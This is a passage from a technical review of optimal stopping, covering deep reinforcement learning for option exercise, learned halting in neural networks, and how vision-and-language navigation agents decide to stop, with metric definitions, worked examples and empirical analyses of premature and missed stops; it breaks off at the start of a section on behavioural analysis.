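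Fathan and Delage (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Stopping with Application in Financial Engineering*, tested three deep versions of Q-learning on an option to sell a share within 38 days. On simulated prices, the version they selected earned 0.0284 of the share's starting price, while the theoretically optimal rule earned 0.0283, each with a margin of 0.0001. Always waiting until the last day earned 0.0282, so the test could hardly distinguish a learned stopping rule from one that never stops early.

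The rules' returns differed more on real share prices. The selected algorithm averaged a 22.0% return on a later period of S&P 500 data, relative to a model-based price for the option. Waiting until the last day returned 13.9%, and a rule calculated from a standard price model returned 5.3%. But small changes to the problem often forced the researchers to search again for good training settings.

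### What the agent never sees

The thousand sale records at the start listed all three offers, but real records would end at the offer the seller accepted. If every past seller had taken the first offer, the records would contain no later offers, and nobody could tell from them whether waiting pays. If only some had, the later offers on record could be unrepresentative. For example, if good houses attract high offers and sell on the first day, the third offers on record would come mostly from poor houses, and the owner of a good house who relied on them would underestimate the value of waiting.

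An agent that learns from its own episodes has the same problem. Suppose that stopping in some state is worth 0.3 and continuing is worth 0.5. An agent that initially estimates the value of continuing at 0.8 will continue, see what happens, and lower its estimate towards 0.5. An agent that starts with an estimate of 0.2 will stop, which ends the episode and leaves the estimate at 0.2. Experience therefore corrects estimates that are too high but not those that are too low, so an agent that stops too early cannot learn that it does.

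The usual remedy is to make the agent act at random some of the time, but this works poorly for stopping. Suppose an agent is inclined to stop in each of five consecutive states, and the reward lies beyond the fifth. If it continues anyway 10% of the time, it gets through all five only once in 100,000 attempts. Early in training, when most actions are random, episodes also tend to end within a few steps, as they did for the kitchen robot. Fathan and Delage therefore picked one stopping day at random for each episode, with every day equally likely. This gave the agent more varied experience than choosing at random at each step, which favoured early stops.

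Option pricing can avoid the missing data. Herrera and colleagues point out that the holder's decision does not influence the share price, so the price follows the same path whether or not the holder stops. A simulator or a file of past prices can supply the whole path. Because the contract also fixes the payoff for stopping at every price, a single path shows what every possible stopping date would have earned.

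However, data from after the stop did not always help. Fathan and Delage could have trained on whole paths, but they got better policies by using only the part of each path before the stop, together with some random stopping days. They suspected that this focused the network's predictive power on the states that mattered.

Navigation lacks both advantages. What a robot sees next depends on where it goes, so there is no single path it would have taken if it hadn't stopped. If the goal is in the kitchen, continuing from the dining room is worth a lot when the robot then turns towards the kitchen, and nothing when it goes upstairs. In an unfamiliar building, the robot also has no formula for the payoff of stopping at its current position. A simulator can partly make up for this during training, because it has the goal's position and can let an episode continue after a wrong stop, as in the earlier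 study of agents that follow gestures. But the agent still has to move well enough to reach the kitchen before it can learn that continuing was worthwhile.

In problems closer to finance, stopping can also affect what happens next. *Deep Learning for the Multiple Optimal Stopping Problem* (Laurière and Talbi, 2025) studies several random processes that influence one another, each with its own stopping time. Stopping one process freezes it and changes how the others develop, so paths simulated without any stops don't show what happens after one stops. The method adds to the state a record of which processes are still running. It draws training examples with different combinations of running and stopped processes, simulates one step from each, and trains a single network at each date to cover all the combinations.

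With 20 processes running, the rule would have to compare about a million combinations of processes to stop. A faster version stops at most one process per step, so it compares only 21 choices, but this introduces a further error when several processes should stop at once. Both versions need a simulator that can start from any chosen state, which a robot in a real house does not have.

### Networks that learn when to stop computing

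A neural network can also learn how long to work on an input before it answers. Here the steps are internal computations, and nothing in the outside world changes while the network continues. Alex Graves introduced an influential method in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016). After each step, the network also outputs a halting value between 0 and 1, and it stops once these values add up to almost 1.

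Suppose the first three halting values are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. Their sum passes 1 at the third step, so the network stops there. The third step gets the remaining weight, 0.6, and the network's answer blends its three outputs with weights 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Training minimizes the error on the task plus a penalty τ times a "ponder cost", which is the number of steps plus the remaining weight, or 3.6 here. The number of steps changes in jumps, so the optimizer has no slope to follow there, but it can lower the remaining weight smoothly by raising the earlier halting values until two steps are enough.

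The penalty τ works like the house seller's fee: another step is worth taking only if it reduces the expected error by more than the penalty it adds. Graves varied τ on a task in which the network had to tell whether the number of ones in a list was odd or even. Without extra steps, the network was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With τ at 0.03 or below, the average error was under 5%. Higher penalties discouraged extra steps so much that the network didn't learn the task reliably. Graves considered this sensitivity to τ a weakness of the method, since the designer has to find a good value by trial.

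*PonderNet* (2021), by Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, treats each halting value as the probability of stopping at that step if the network has not stopped already. Values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 therefore mean a 10% chance of stopping at the first step, 27% at the second (0.9 × 0.3) and about 50% at the third (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8), leaving about 13% for later steps. Each step produces a complete answer. Training minimizes the average error of these answers, weighted by the probability of stopping at each step, so the answers themselves are never blended. Becker and colleagues weight payoffs the same way in their soft stopping decision.

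PonderNet penalizes halting probabilities that depart from a geometric distribution, rather than adding a fixed penalty for each step. A geometric distribution is what results from a constant chance of stopping at every step. The designer sets that chance, which determines the expected number of steps. The penalty also keeps some probability on later steps, so training continues to score answers from steps the network would seldom reach. This reduces the missing-data problem, and it is possible because running a few more internal steps during training takes little compute.

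PonderNet was almost always right on a harder version of the odd-or-even task, where the test lists contained more ones than any training list, while adaptive computation time did no better than guessing. PonderNet was also less sensitive to its main setting, the expected number of steps. It solved the original task across a wide range of values and failed only when the designer set this number to about 1.1, which left almost no room for a second step.

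## Why must navigation agents declare that they have arrived?

A simulator can end an episode once the agent reaches the goal, but nothing in a real house does this for a robot. Navigation agents must therefore choose the stop action themselves, and the scoring metric determines which stopping mistakes show up in the results.

### How stopping became part of the task

In Room-to-Room, Anderson and colleagues required a stop action because stopping in the right place shows that the agent understood the task and frees it to do something else there. An episode succeeds if the agent stops less than 3 metres from the goal along the shortest walkable route. The photographed viewpoints are 2.25 metres apart on average, so the agent can be off by about one viewpoint. Every route is at least 5 metres long, so an agent can't succeed by stopping where it starts.

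The 2018 working group (Anderson and colleagues) extended the requirement to navigation in general, so that an agent could not succeed just by stumbling on the goal. The group specified that the evaluator should use the agent's position when the agent produces DONE, even if it was closer earlier. They also recommended measuring distance along the shortest walkable path, because a robot can be half a metre from a refrigerator with a wall in between.

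Room-to-Room's results show how well an agent can do by stopping after a fixed number of moves. One baseline agent ignored the directions, turned to a random heading, moved forward five times and stopped. The reference routes are all four to six moves long, so this agent succeeded in 16.3% of episodes in new buildings. The teacher-forced agent, which had trained on thousands of written directions, succeeded in 19.6%.

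When the goal is an object, the evaluator also has to decide what counts as reaching it. In *ObjectNav Revisited*, Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020) recommend requiring the agent to produce the stop action somewhere it can physically stand, within about 1 metre of the object's surface and with the object in view. They suggest starting with a threshold of one visible pixel. In a more lenient version, the agent only has to stop where it could see the object if it turned or tilted its camera. This version suits a robot whose navigation program hands over to another program that picks things up.

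### Three scores and five agents

For N test episodes, the three most common scores are:

SR = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ

OSR = (1/N) Σ Oᵢ

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

SR is the *success rate*, where Sᵢ is 1 if the agent stops close enough to the goal in episode i and 0 otherwise. OSR is the *oracle success rate*, where Oᵢ is 1 if the agent was close enough at any point in the episode, wherever it stopped. SPL, which the 2018 working group proposed as the main score, is *success weighted by path length*. In its formula, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path from the start to the goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent walked. An agent that succeeds by stopping 2 metres short of the goal may have walked less than the shortest path. The maximum in the formula keeps its score from exceeding 1.

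Suppose five agents walk the same straight corridor, with the goal 10 metres ahead and a success threshold of 3 metres.

| Agent | Distance walked | Final distance from goal | Success | Oracle success | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stops at the goal | 10 m | 0 m | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B overshoots by 5 m, returns and stops | 20 m | 0 m | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C passes the goal and stops 5 m beyond it | 15 m | 5 m | 0 | 1 | 0 |
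| D stops 4 m short | 6 m | 4 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E reaches the goal, turns on the spot fifty times and stops | 10 m | 0 m | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Together they have an SR of 60%, an OSR of 80% and an SPL of 0.5. The working group expected an SPL of 0.5 to be good performance in complex, unfamiliar buildings.

The results depend on how close to the goal an agent must stop. The working group's default threshold was twice the width of the agent's body, or 0.4 metres for a robot 20 centimetres wide. A robot that stops 2 metres from the goal succeeds under Room-to-Room's rule but fails under the working group's. The threshold also determines what counts as a missed stop, since a robot that passes 1 metre from the goal has missed one only if 1 metre is close enough. The group suggested reporting SPL over a range of thresholds as an additional check.

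SPL also depends on route length. Overshooting halves B's score on a 10-metre route, but the same mistake on a 30-metre route would leave it with 0.75. Batra and colleagues therefore warn against comparing SPL between datasets with different route lengths. They also point out that SPL treats all failures alike, so an agent that walks 30 metres and stops just outside the threshold gets the same zero as one that never moves.

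This all-or-nothing scoring makes SPL noisy. Suppose an agent takes nearly the same efficient path every time and scores 0.9 when it succeeds, but small movement errors make it equally likely to stop just inside the threshold or just outside it. Its expected SPL is 0.45, but its measured score over 100 episodes could easily be anywhere between 0.36 and 0.54.

### What the gap between OSR and SR leaves out

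Researchers often subtract SR from OSR to measure how badly an agent stops. In the corridor, the gap of 20 percentage points comes entirely from C, which walked past the goal and never returned. B also missed a stop but recovered, and D stopped before it came within 3 metres of the goal, so neither adds to the gap. An agent that stopped on its first step in every episode would have an SR and an OSR of zero, and therefore no gap.

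As a result, an agent can narrow the gap by getting worse. Suppose an agent comes close to the goal in 60 of 100 episodes and stops there in 40, for a gap of 20 points. A new version stops more readily. In 15 of those 60 episodes it stops before it gets close, so it comes close in only 45 and stops successfully in 38. The gap falls to 7 points, but the success rate also falls, from 40% to 38%.

OSR alone can't identify premature stops. D's scores would be the same if it had gone down the wrong corridor and walked until its step budget ran out. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator has to record whether the agent chose to stop and whether it had been near the goal before that.

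OSR can also rise without any improvement in navigation. An agent's closest distance to the goal never increases as it walks further, so a robot that tours every room in the house will achieve an OSR of 100% even if it can't recognize the goal. This may have affected Room-to-Room's results slightly. In new buildings, the teacher-forced agent walked 10.67 metres on average and the student-forced agent 8.39 metres. The teacher-forced agent had the slightly higher OSR, 29.1% against 28.4%, but its SR was about two points lower. The larger gap between its OSR and SR could mean that it was worse at recognizing the goal, or that its longer walks took it past more places. Reporting path length next to OSR lets readers see that the second explanation is possible.

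Even a careful agent may be unable to close the gap, because OSR is the success rate it would have with perfect foresight about when to stop. People who followed the Room-to-Room directions on the test set had an OSR of 90.2% and an SR of 86.4%. This gap of about four points is a more realistic target for an agent than zero.

### The cost of looking and the cost of walking

Agent E wastes fifty actions, but its SPL is still 1 because turning adds no distance. Batra and colleagues list this among SPL's known problems and note that an agent could turn in a full circle before every move without lowering its score. They also explain that measuring distance makes it possible to compare robots with different sets of actions.

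In optimal stopping terms, the choice of score determines how much an agent loses by taking another look. Suppose a robot has walked 10 metres and is 70% sure that it has reached the goal, and that walking 1 metre further and back would tell it for certain. If it stops now, its expected SPL is 0.7. If it checks and finds it was right, the extra 2 metres reduce its score to 10/12, or 0.83, which contributes 0.58 to the expected score because it happens 70% of the time. To make up the remaining 0.12, the robot would need to go on to find the goal often and efficiently enough to average at least 0.39 in the cases where it was wrong.

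If SR were the only score, the robot should always check, as long as it has enough steps left. Under SPL, it should also check if turning on the spot is enough, because turning adds nothing to the path length. An agent trained to maximize SPL therefore has a reason to look around freely before stopping, but to avoid walking anywhere to check. Whether that is sensible depends on the robot, since turning a real one takes time and battery power.

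### Two kinds of oracle stop

Researchers can measure how much an agent loses through bad stopping by replacing its stopping decision with a perfect one. Oracle success rate (OSR) does this after the run has ended, counting the run as a success if any point on the agent's path was close enough to the goal. The calculation needs only the recorded path and the goal's position.

A *prospective* oracle stop makes the stopping decision for the agent as it walks. *Learning to Stop* (2020) studied an agent that follows instructions through city streets, with one component for choosing directions and another for deciding whether to stop. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the stopping component with an oracle that signals a stop when the agent reaches the goal. In another, they gave the agent perfect directions but let it decide when to stop. Comparing the two helps separate navigation errors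 from stopping errors.

Both kinds of oracle would stop C at the goal. A retrospective oracle can't help D, because no point on D's 6-metre path is close enough to the goal. A prospective oracle would overrule D's early stop and make it choose another move, and D would succeed if it then continued down the corridor. A prospective oracle can therefore correct premature stops as well as missed ones. If an agent's moves are not random, its success rate with a prospective oracle is never lower than its OSR under the same step budget.

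This makes the prospective test more complete but harder to interpret. An agent that has decided to stop may have no good plan for continuing, and may not have met such a situation in training. It might wander until it happens to reach the goal, and the oracle would then stop it and record a success. Even a random walker would do well with a large enough step budget. The result is therefore meaningful only together with the step budget, and is best compared with a random walker's result under the same oracle.

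### Scores for the route and the time

SPL ignores which route the agent followed and how much time it took, and later scores address these two limits. *Stay on the Path* (Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the directions describe a winding route to a goal close to the start. An agent that ignores the directions and goes straight to the goal gets an SPL of 1, while one that follows the winding route closely gets 0.17.

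Taking the wrong route can be dangerous if the directions were meant to keep a robot out of certain rooms. The route also matters when judging whether an agent stopped correctly. Jain and colleagues built a dataset of longer routes, Room-for-Room, by joining pairs of Room-to-Room routes, and some of these end where they began. On such a route, an agent that stops immediately is at the goal, so its SR and OSR are both 1 even though it followed none of the directions.

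*Touchdown* (2018), a benchmark in which agents follow directions through photographs of New York streets, introduced *success weighted by edit distance* (SED). A failed run scores zero. A successful run scores one minus a penalty, which is the number of edits needed to turn the agent's route into the reference route, divided by the length of the longer route. Each edit inserts, deletes or replaces one point on the route. The comparison is strict, so an agent that walks parallel to the reference route the whole way can score zero.

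Jain and colleagues' own score, *coverage weighted by length score* (CLS), gives partial credit for staying near the route:

coverage = average over reference points r of exp(−d(r, P)/d_th)

CLS = coverage × L / (L + |L − p|)

Here d(r, P) is the distance from point r to the nearest point on the agent's path P, d_th is the success threshold, and p is the length of P. L is the coverage multiplied by the length of the reference route, so an agent that covers half the route should walk about half the route's length. In the winding example, the agent that went straight to the goal gets a CLS of 0.23, and the one that followed the route gets 0.87.

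CLS doesn't depend on the order in which the agent visits the points. Suppose someone asks a robot to pick up the newspaper at the front door, leave it in the bedroom and come back. A robot that goes to the bedroom first can get full marks. Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, corrected this with a method from speech processing. Dynamic time warping matches the points of two paths in order, start to start and end to end, so that the total distance between matched points, called DTW, is as small as possible. The normalized score is

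nDTW = exp(−DTW / (|R| × d_th)),

where |R| is the number of points on the reference route. A stricter version, SDTW, multiplies nDTW by success.

To account for time, *Success Weighted by Completion Time* replaces the two path lengths in SPL with times. Its score, SCT, is

SCT = S × T / max(C, T),

where C is the time the agent took and T is the shortest time in which that robot could have reached the goal. The robots in that study moved at up to 0.25 metres per second and turned at up to 10 degrees per second, choosing one action each second. At those speeds, agent E needs 40 seconds for the corridor and another 50 for its turns, so its SCT is 40/90, or 0.44. The study also describes an earlier score that counts actions instead of seconds. The two can differ when the quickest path isn't the shortest, for example because a robot can take a wide curve without slowing down.

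The next table applies these scores to the five agents, with one reference point per metre and the speeds above.

| Agent | SED | CLS | nDTW | SDTW | SCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stops at the goal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B overshoots and returns | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| C stops 5 m beyond | 0 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| D stops 4 m short | 0 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0 | 0 |
| E turns fifty times | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.44 |

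CLS and nDTW both rank B last, although only C and D stopped in the wrong place. Both scores penalize B for doubling the length of its path by going back to the goal. Ilharco and colleagues argue that nDTW captures the importance of the goal because it always matches the two final points, but here that match contributes only 5 of C's 15 metres of mismatch. Neither score is a good measure of stopping on its own. Multiplying either score by success restores the penalty for a wrong stop, but C and D then both get zero again, so the result no longer distinguishes stopping late from stopping early.

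Ilharco and colleagues also tested their scores against human judgment. Nine people ranked simulated paths by which they would prefer a robot to take if told to follow a given route. The nDTW ranking agreed with theirs better than the CLS ranking in 162 comparisons and worse in 46. SDTW did better than SPL in 219 comparisons and worse in 17. Because people were judging how a robot should follow a prescribed route, the test favoured scores based on comparison with that route. These results are weaker evidence for tasks such as finding a chair, where any sensible route will do.

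### What studies report in 2026

Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*, still define SR, OSR and SPL much as researchers did in 2018, and they add nDTW and SDTW to measure route-following. They interpret a large gap between OSR and SR as a sign that agents have difficulty learning when to stop. This is reasonable for agents that walk similar distances, but a small gap is not evidence that an agent stops well.

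Their definitions are also looser than the working group's in two ways. They measure the final distance to the goal in a straight line, so a robot on the other side of a wall from the goal could pass. They also describe SR as the share of episodes in which the agent stops near the goal, but their formula checks only its final position. Taken literally, the formula would let an agent succeed if its step budget ran out near the goal, but the agent would fail under the 2018 rule because it never produced DONE.

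Papers still commonly report OSR alongside SR, and the two can differ widely. In *IntentionNav* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must infer from an indirect request which object a person wants, the OSR was 0.687 and the SR was 0.249.

*STOPWATCH* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports how often an agent searching for an object comes within 0.25 metres of the goal, how often it succeeds, and how often it stops before it has ever come that close. These figures separate premature stops from failures after arrival, which the gap between OSR and SR can't do. The paper leaves SPL out of its main results because the shortest path is an unfair standard for an agent that has to search. If a towel could be in any of three rooms, even a perfect searcher will sometimes try the wrong room first.

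Liu and colleagues also found that the evaluator can misjudge a stop. In a widely used benchmark for object search, a stop counts only if the object's label matches the goal word, so an agent looking for a couch fails if it stops at one labelled "sofa". Other objects have the wrong label or no label. They merged 2,408 labels into 540 classes and removed the faulty episodes, which made up about 23% of the episodes whose goal categories the agents had not trained on. The search program that had produced their training demonstrations then succeeded in 96% of the remaining episodes, compared with 72% under the official rules.

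The correction lowered some scores, because it also requires the goal to fill more than 5% of the image from a viewpoint close to where the agent stops. On a simpler benchmark with six kinds of object, the systems Uni-NaVid and Nav-R² scored 62.5% and 58.1% under the official rules. Under the corrected rules, Uni-NaVid fell to 49.0% and Nav-R² only to 56.7%, which put Nav-R² ahead.

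## How often do navigation agents stop in the wrong place, and why?

The first Room-to-Room results, from 2017, can be used to estimate how often agents that came close enough to the goal also stopped close enough to it. The estimate is the success rate (SR) divided by the oracle success rate (OSR), which counts a run as successful if the agent was close enough at any point. In new buildings, this share was 77% for the student-forced agent that Anderson and colleagues trained and 74% for the baseline that always stopped after five moves.

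By this measure, the trained agent was little better at stopping than a rule that stops after a fixed number of moves on these short, similar routes. It was no better at stopping in the buildings it had trained in, where it got close to the goal in 52.9% of episodes and stopped successfully in 73% of those.

Later agents did better. *Mind the Gap* (Zhao, Qi and Wu, 2023) compared OSR and SR for four strong agents, again with a retrospective oracle. OSR was 7 to 9 points above SR on Room-to-Room and 2.9 to 4.4 points above it on REVERIE, where the agent receives a short description of a distant object instead of step-by-step directions. The table compares two of these agents, HOP and DUET, with the earlier ones on Room-to-Room.

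| Who walked | OSR | SR | SR as a share of OSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five moves, then stop (2017) | 22.0% | 16.3% | 74% |
| Teacher-forced agent (2017) | 29.1% | 19.6% | 67% |
| Student-forced agent (2017) | 28.4% | 21.8% | 77% |
| HOP (2023 results) | 71% | 64% | 90% |
| DUET (2023 results) | 81% | 72% | 89% |
| People (2017, test buildings) | 90.2% | 86.4% | 96% |

DUET has a wider gap than the student-forced agent, 9 points against 6.6, but it stops much more reliably once it is close. The smaller gaps on REVERIE are also misleading. HOP has a gap of only about 4 points there, but it got close to the goal in 36% of episodes and stopped successfully in 88% of those, a slightly lower share than on Room-to-Room.

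### Replacing the stop while the agent walks

A retrospective oracle cannot correct a premature stop, so all the figures above exclude premature stops. *Learning to Stop* (2020) used a prospective oracle on Touchdown's street routes. The full agent completed 19.48% of tasks. It completed 30.63% when it was given perfect directions but decided for itself when to stop, and 61.04% when it chose its own directions but stopped perfectly.

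An agent with perfect directions cannot take a wrong turn, so its failures in the other 69% of tasks came from stopping in the wrong place. More surprisingly, the agent's own choice of streets led to the goal in 61% of tasks. In about two thirds of those, the agent had either stopped before the goal or walked past it. Some of the gain may come from wandering, though.

*Learning to Map for Active Semantic Goal Navigation* (2021) reports a similar result for object search, using an agent that predicts a map of the rooms it hasn't seen yet. On 795 difficult episodes, a prospective oracle stop raised the success rate considerably, which suggests that the agent often chose good places to go but didn't recognize that it had arrived. Even with an oracle stop and perfect short-range paths, though, it succeeded in only 80% of episodes.

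*AlphaNav* (Karim, Tabassum and colleagues, 2026) tested a compact agent on a continuous version of Room-to-Room. The agent moves 25 centimetres or turns 15 degrees at a time, rather than jumping between photographed viewpoints, and can take up to 500 such actions. It builds on a small pretrained model for images and text but doesn't write out its actions as text. A separate output gives a probability of stopping, and the agent stops when this exceeds 0.9. The researchers trained three copies from different random starting points and ran one of them with a prospective oracle that stops the agent within 1.5 metres of the goal.

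| Who chooses the route | Agent's own stop | Oracle stop |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown agent (2020) | 19.5% | 61.0% |
| Oracle, for the Touchdown agent | 30.6% | 100% by construction |
| AlphaNav (2026) | 53.6% | 72.5% |
| Oracle, for AlphaNav | 84.6% | 99.7% |

On Touchdown, perfect stopping helps far more than perfect directions (42 points against 11), but for AlphaNav, perfect directions help more than perfect stopping (31 points against 19). Differences between the tasks explain part of this. The Touchdown agent chooses a direction only at intersections but must decide whether to stop at every step. AlphaNav has to find its way through rooms, where it can take a wrong turn at almost any moment.

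The two route oracles also differ. AlphaNav's oracle always points along the shortest path to the goal from the agent's current position, so an agent that walks past the goal gets directions back to it and another chance to stop. This makes the agent's stopping look better than it would if the agent could follow the route only once.

### Stopping short or getting lost

Averaged over the three copies, AlphaNav's 1,839 episodes in new buildings ended as follows:

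- 53.3% succeeded.
- 34.0% ended with a stop, although the agent had never been within 3 metres of the goal when it made a decision.
- 8.5% ended with a stop somewhere else after the agent had been within 3 metres.
- 4.2% ended without a stop.

The 8.9-point gap between OSR and SR covers the third group and the few agents in the fourth that had passed the goal. The second group, which the gap leaves out, is almost four times as large, so premature stops are this agent's main problem.

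Few of the wrong stops were near misses. In 32.4% of episodes, the agent stopped more than 5 metres from the goal. "Premature" can describe an agent that stopped halfway down the correct hallway and needed only to keep going, or one that was already lost and stopped in the wrong wing of the building.

Comparing the two oracles helps to separate stopping short from getting lost. The copy that Karim and colleagues tested came within 3 metres of the goal in 62.2% of episodes, and the prospective oracle raised its success rate to 72.5%. So in at least 10.3% of episodes, the agent stopped before getting close, although its own navigation would have taken it to the goal. Better stopping alone would not have been enough in the 27.5% of episodes that failed even with the prospective oracle. The agent therefore stopped short in at least a quarter of the episodes in which it never got close, and it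 probably got lost in most of the others.

"Stopping short" describes some of these episodes only loosely, because a lost agent given more time will sometimes reach the goal by luck. Ordinary episodes averaged about 94 actions, but under the oracle the agent could continue to 500.

Drones that search for objects also stop short, even with the target in view. In *Dual-Layer Semantic-Spatial Belief Mapping for Aerial Object Goal Navigation* (2026), the drone chose to stop in 51% of flights, and only 42% of those stops were correct. Wrong stops therefore ended about 29% of all flights, compared with 27.5% for the step budget and 21.5% for collisions. According to the paper, wrong stops happen because a drone can recognize the target with high confidence while it is still too far away for the stop to count.

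### How small errors add up

*Learning to Stop* points out that a wrong stop does more harm than a wrong turn because the agent cannot undo it. Small chances of error therefore add up over a route, even though no single decision is harder. If the agent has a 2% chance of stopping wrongly at each step, as in the earlier 50-step example, and the errors are independent, about half of all 35-step routes still end early (1 − 0.98^35, or 51%).

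Karim and colleagues sorted 142,458 of AlphaNav's decisions by the predicted probability of stopping and the distance to the goal. Their counts imply that the agent made about 126,000 decisions more than 3 metres from the goal and wrongly stopped at roughly 2,350 of them, or 1.9%. This low rate was still enough to end 42.5% of all episodes in the wrong place.

The same errors look much worse as a share of stops. *RobustNav* (2021), a benchmark that tests agents under disturbances such as degraded camera images, measures the share of an agent's stops that are out of range of the goal, which is 44% for AlphaNav. Both percentages are correct, because the agent makes so many decisions far from the goal that even rare mistaken stops there are nearly as numerous as its correct stops.

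The agent could require stronger evidence before it stops, but then it would miss more goals. Suppose the agent scores each place and stops when the score passes a threshold. Scores at the goal and elsewhere follow two bell curves of equal width, and a random score from the goal is higher than a random score from elsewhere 89% of the time. AlphaNav's stopping output separates places near the goal from other places about this well. Suppose also that the agent follows a perfect 35-step route and sees the goal only once.

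| False-stop rate per step | Reaches the goal without stopping | Stops once there | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 24% | 49% | 12% |
| 2% | 49% | 37% | 18% |
| 1% | 70% | 28% | 19% |
| 0.5% | 84% | 20% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 9% | 8% |

Even at the best threshold, this agent succeeds only about one time in five. Real agents do better because they usually get several looks near the goal, and because their errors are not independent. An agent that correctly rejects a hallway once will probably reject it again a step later. In the table, success hardly changes between a false-stop rate of 2% and one of 0.5%, because the goals a stricter threshold misses nearly cancel out the premature stops it prevents.

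Karim and colleagues found a similarly flat curve when they replayed AlphaNav's recorded episodes with lower stopping thresholds. The replay gives exact results because a lower threshold can only end the same path earlier. Success was 53.3% at the original threshold of 0.9, 51.6% at 0.6 and 48.5% at 0.3. Even choosing the best threshold for each building after seeing the results gave only 54.2%. In one failed episode, the agent passed close to the goal with a stopping probability of 0.82, just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to catch that case would have caused more premature stops elsewhere.

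The false-stop rate changes along the route, so a fixed rate per step is only a rough model. For one copy of AlphaNav, the share of decisions that were stops more than 5 metres from the goal rose to 10% by the ninth to eleventh decisions.

### Too few examples of stopping

In a demonstration of a 35-step route, only one of the 36 labels is "stop", so a network that never stops would still match 97% of them. *Learning to Stop* tested the effect of this imbalance by removing the extra weight that its training gave to stop labels. Task completion fell from 19.48% to 12.65%, which the paper attributes to the agent learning to prefer not stopping because that label was so much more common.

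This is good evidence that rare stop labels cause missed stops. Rare labels don't explain premature stops, since an agent trained on few examples of stopping should stop too rarely. AlphaNav also had far more than one stop example per route, because its training labelled every position within 2 metres of the goal as a place to stop. Other positions outnumbered these by less than five to one, and the training weights made up for the difference. The agent still stopped prematurely in a third of its episodes.

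Karim and colleagues then focused training on the stopping decisions that were difficult for the network and gave the agent more practice on routes it chose itself. This reduced the stopping output's calibration error, the average gap between its predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies, from 0.070 to 0.034. But the agent still stopped more than 5 metres from the goal in 33.3% of episodes, compared with 32.9% before, and its success rate hardly changed.

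### Not recognizing the target

For agents that search for objects, the best-supported explanation is that they fail to recognize the target or misjudge how far away it is. Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with goal categories that their agent had not trained on. The agent came within 0.25 metres of the goal in 76% of episodes but succeeded in only 52%. They then gave the same agent a short text before each action, listing the objects in view and the distance to the goal from the simulator's records. The agent still had to choose every action, including the stop.

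Success rose to 89%. The share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal but failed fell from 24% to 5%, and it never stopped in the wrong place. The agent also reached the goal more often, in 94% of episodes, presumably in part because it no longer stopped at the wrong object on the way. It had evidently learned what to do on arrival and was missing only the information that it had arrived. Because the text supplied both the objects and the distance, this result doesn't show which of the two mattered more.

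Liu and colleagues link this failure to the scarcity of stop labels. Exploration looks much the same in the demonstrations whatever the goal is, so an agent can learn to search from every step and reuse that skill for a new object. But it learns to recognize the goal from only one stop per demonstration, and only for the objects in the training set. In one of their examples, another system, LightNav-0, came within 0.25 metres of a flower vase at step 40 with the vase in view, but turned away and stopped at step 280, 7.4 metres from the vase.

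If poor recognition causes agents to miss stops, they should miss more when the goal is less familiar. *HM3D-OVON* (2024), a benchmark for finding many kinds of household object, compared three sets of goals, each less similar to the training goals than the last. Across the three sets, the rate at which an agent entered the success area but then left and stopped elsewhere rose from 2.2% to 11.4% to 17.8%. The rate at which it ignored a goal it had seen rose from 2.6% to 16.8%. The rate at which it never saw the goal, which poor recognition cannot explain, rose much less.

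Agents also stop in the wrong place when they mistake another object for the target. In *Decide Before You Move* (2026), a system with a separate object detector searched for six kinds of object in 600 episodes. It succeeded in 422, and had correctly located the target in all but one of those. In 72 of the 178 failures, the system stopped at an object it had mistaken for the target. It rarely failed once it had located the right object.

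Some agents stop without seeing anything that resembles the goal. *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectNav* (2021) calls this "quitting" and describes it as a frequent failure of one of its agents, which stopped after a reasonable search. The agent had nothing in view to mistake for the goal. Like the robot at the dead end, it may have stopped because every other action scored badly.

### Losing track of the directions

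An agent that follows directions must also know how much of them it has completed, because "stop at the door" may refer to the third door it reaches rather than the first. *Learning to Stop* describes two street routes that show how this problem differs from poor recognition. On one, the target was beside a black fire hydrant, but a baseline agent stopped where another black hydrant was visible. On the other, better object recognition alone would not have prevented the error, because the baseline recognized the correct parking pay station but stopped immediately, although the directions said to go "slightly past it".

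AlphaNav's stopping decision depends heavily on what the agent remembers. It normally receives eight earlier images along with the current one. When Karim and colleagues gave it only four, its success rate in buildings from the training set fell from 62.7% to 18.0%, and with none it never stopped. These results exaggerate the role of memory, because the agent had always trained with eight images. When they trained a simpler version of the agent with a shorter memory, success in new buildings fell only from 39.4% to 36.1%, and stops more than 5 metres from the goal rose from 44.5% to 49.3% of episodes.

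These results suggest that a record of the route helps an agent stop in the right place, but they are weaker evidence than the recognition experiment because nobody in these studies gave an agent a perfect account of its progress through the directions while leaving everything else unchanged. Losing track of the directions also can't explain all stopping errors, since agents that search for a named object stop in the wrong place too, and they have no directions to follow.

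### Agents that respond to "stop" and still stop wrongly

Yang, Majumdar and Lee (2023) found in *Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents* that agents respond strongly to instructions to stop, which seems to contradict much of the findings above. They used routes for which the dataset records where the speaker was while saying each part of the directions, so they could cut a route short and cut the directions at the matching point. They then forced an agent along the shortened route and recorded the probability it assigned to stopping at the last viewpoint.

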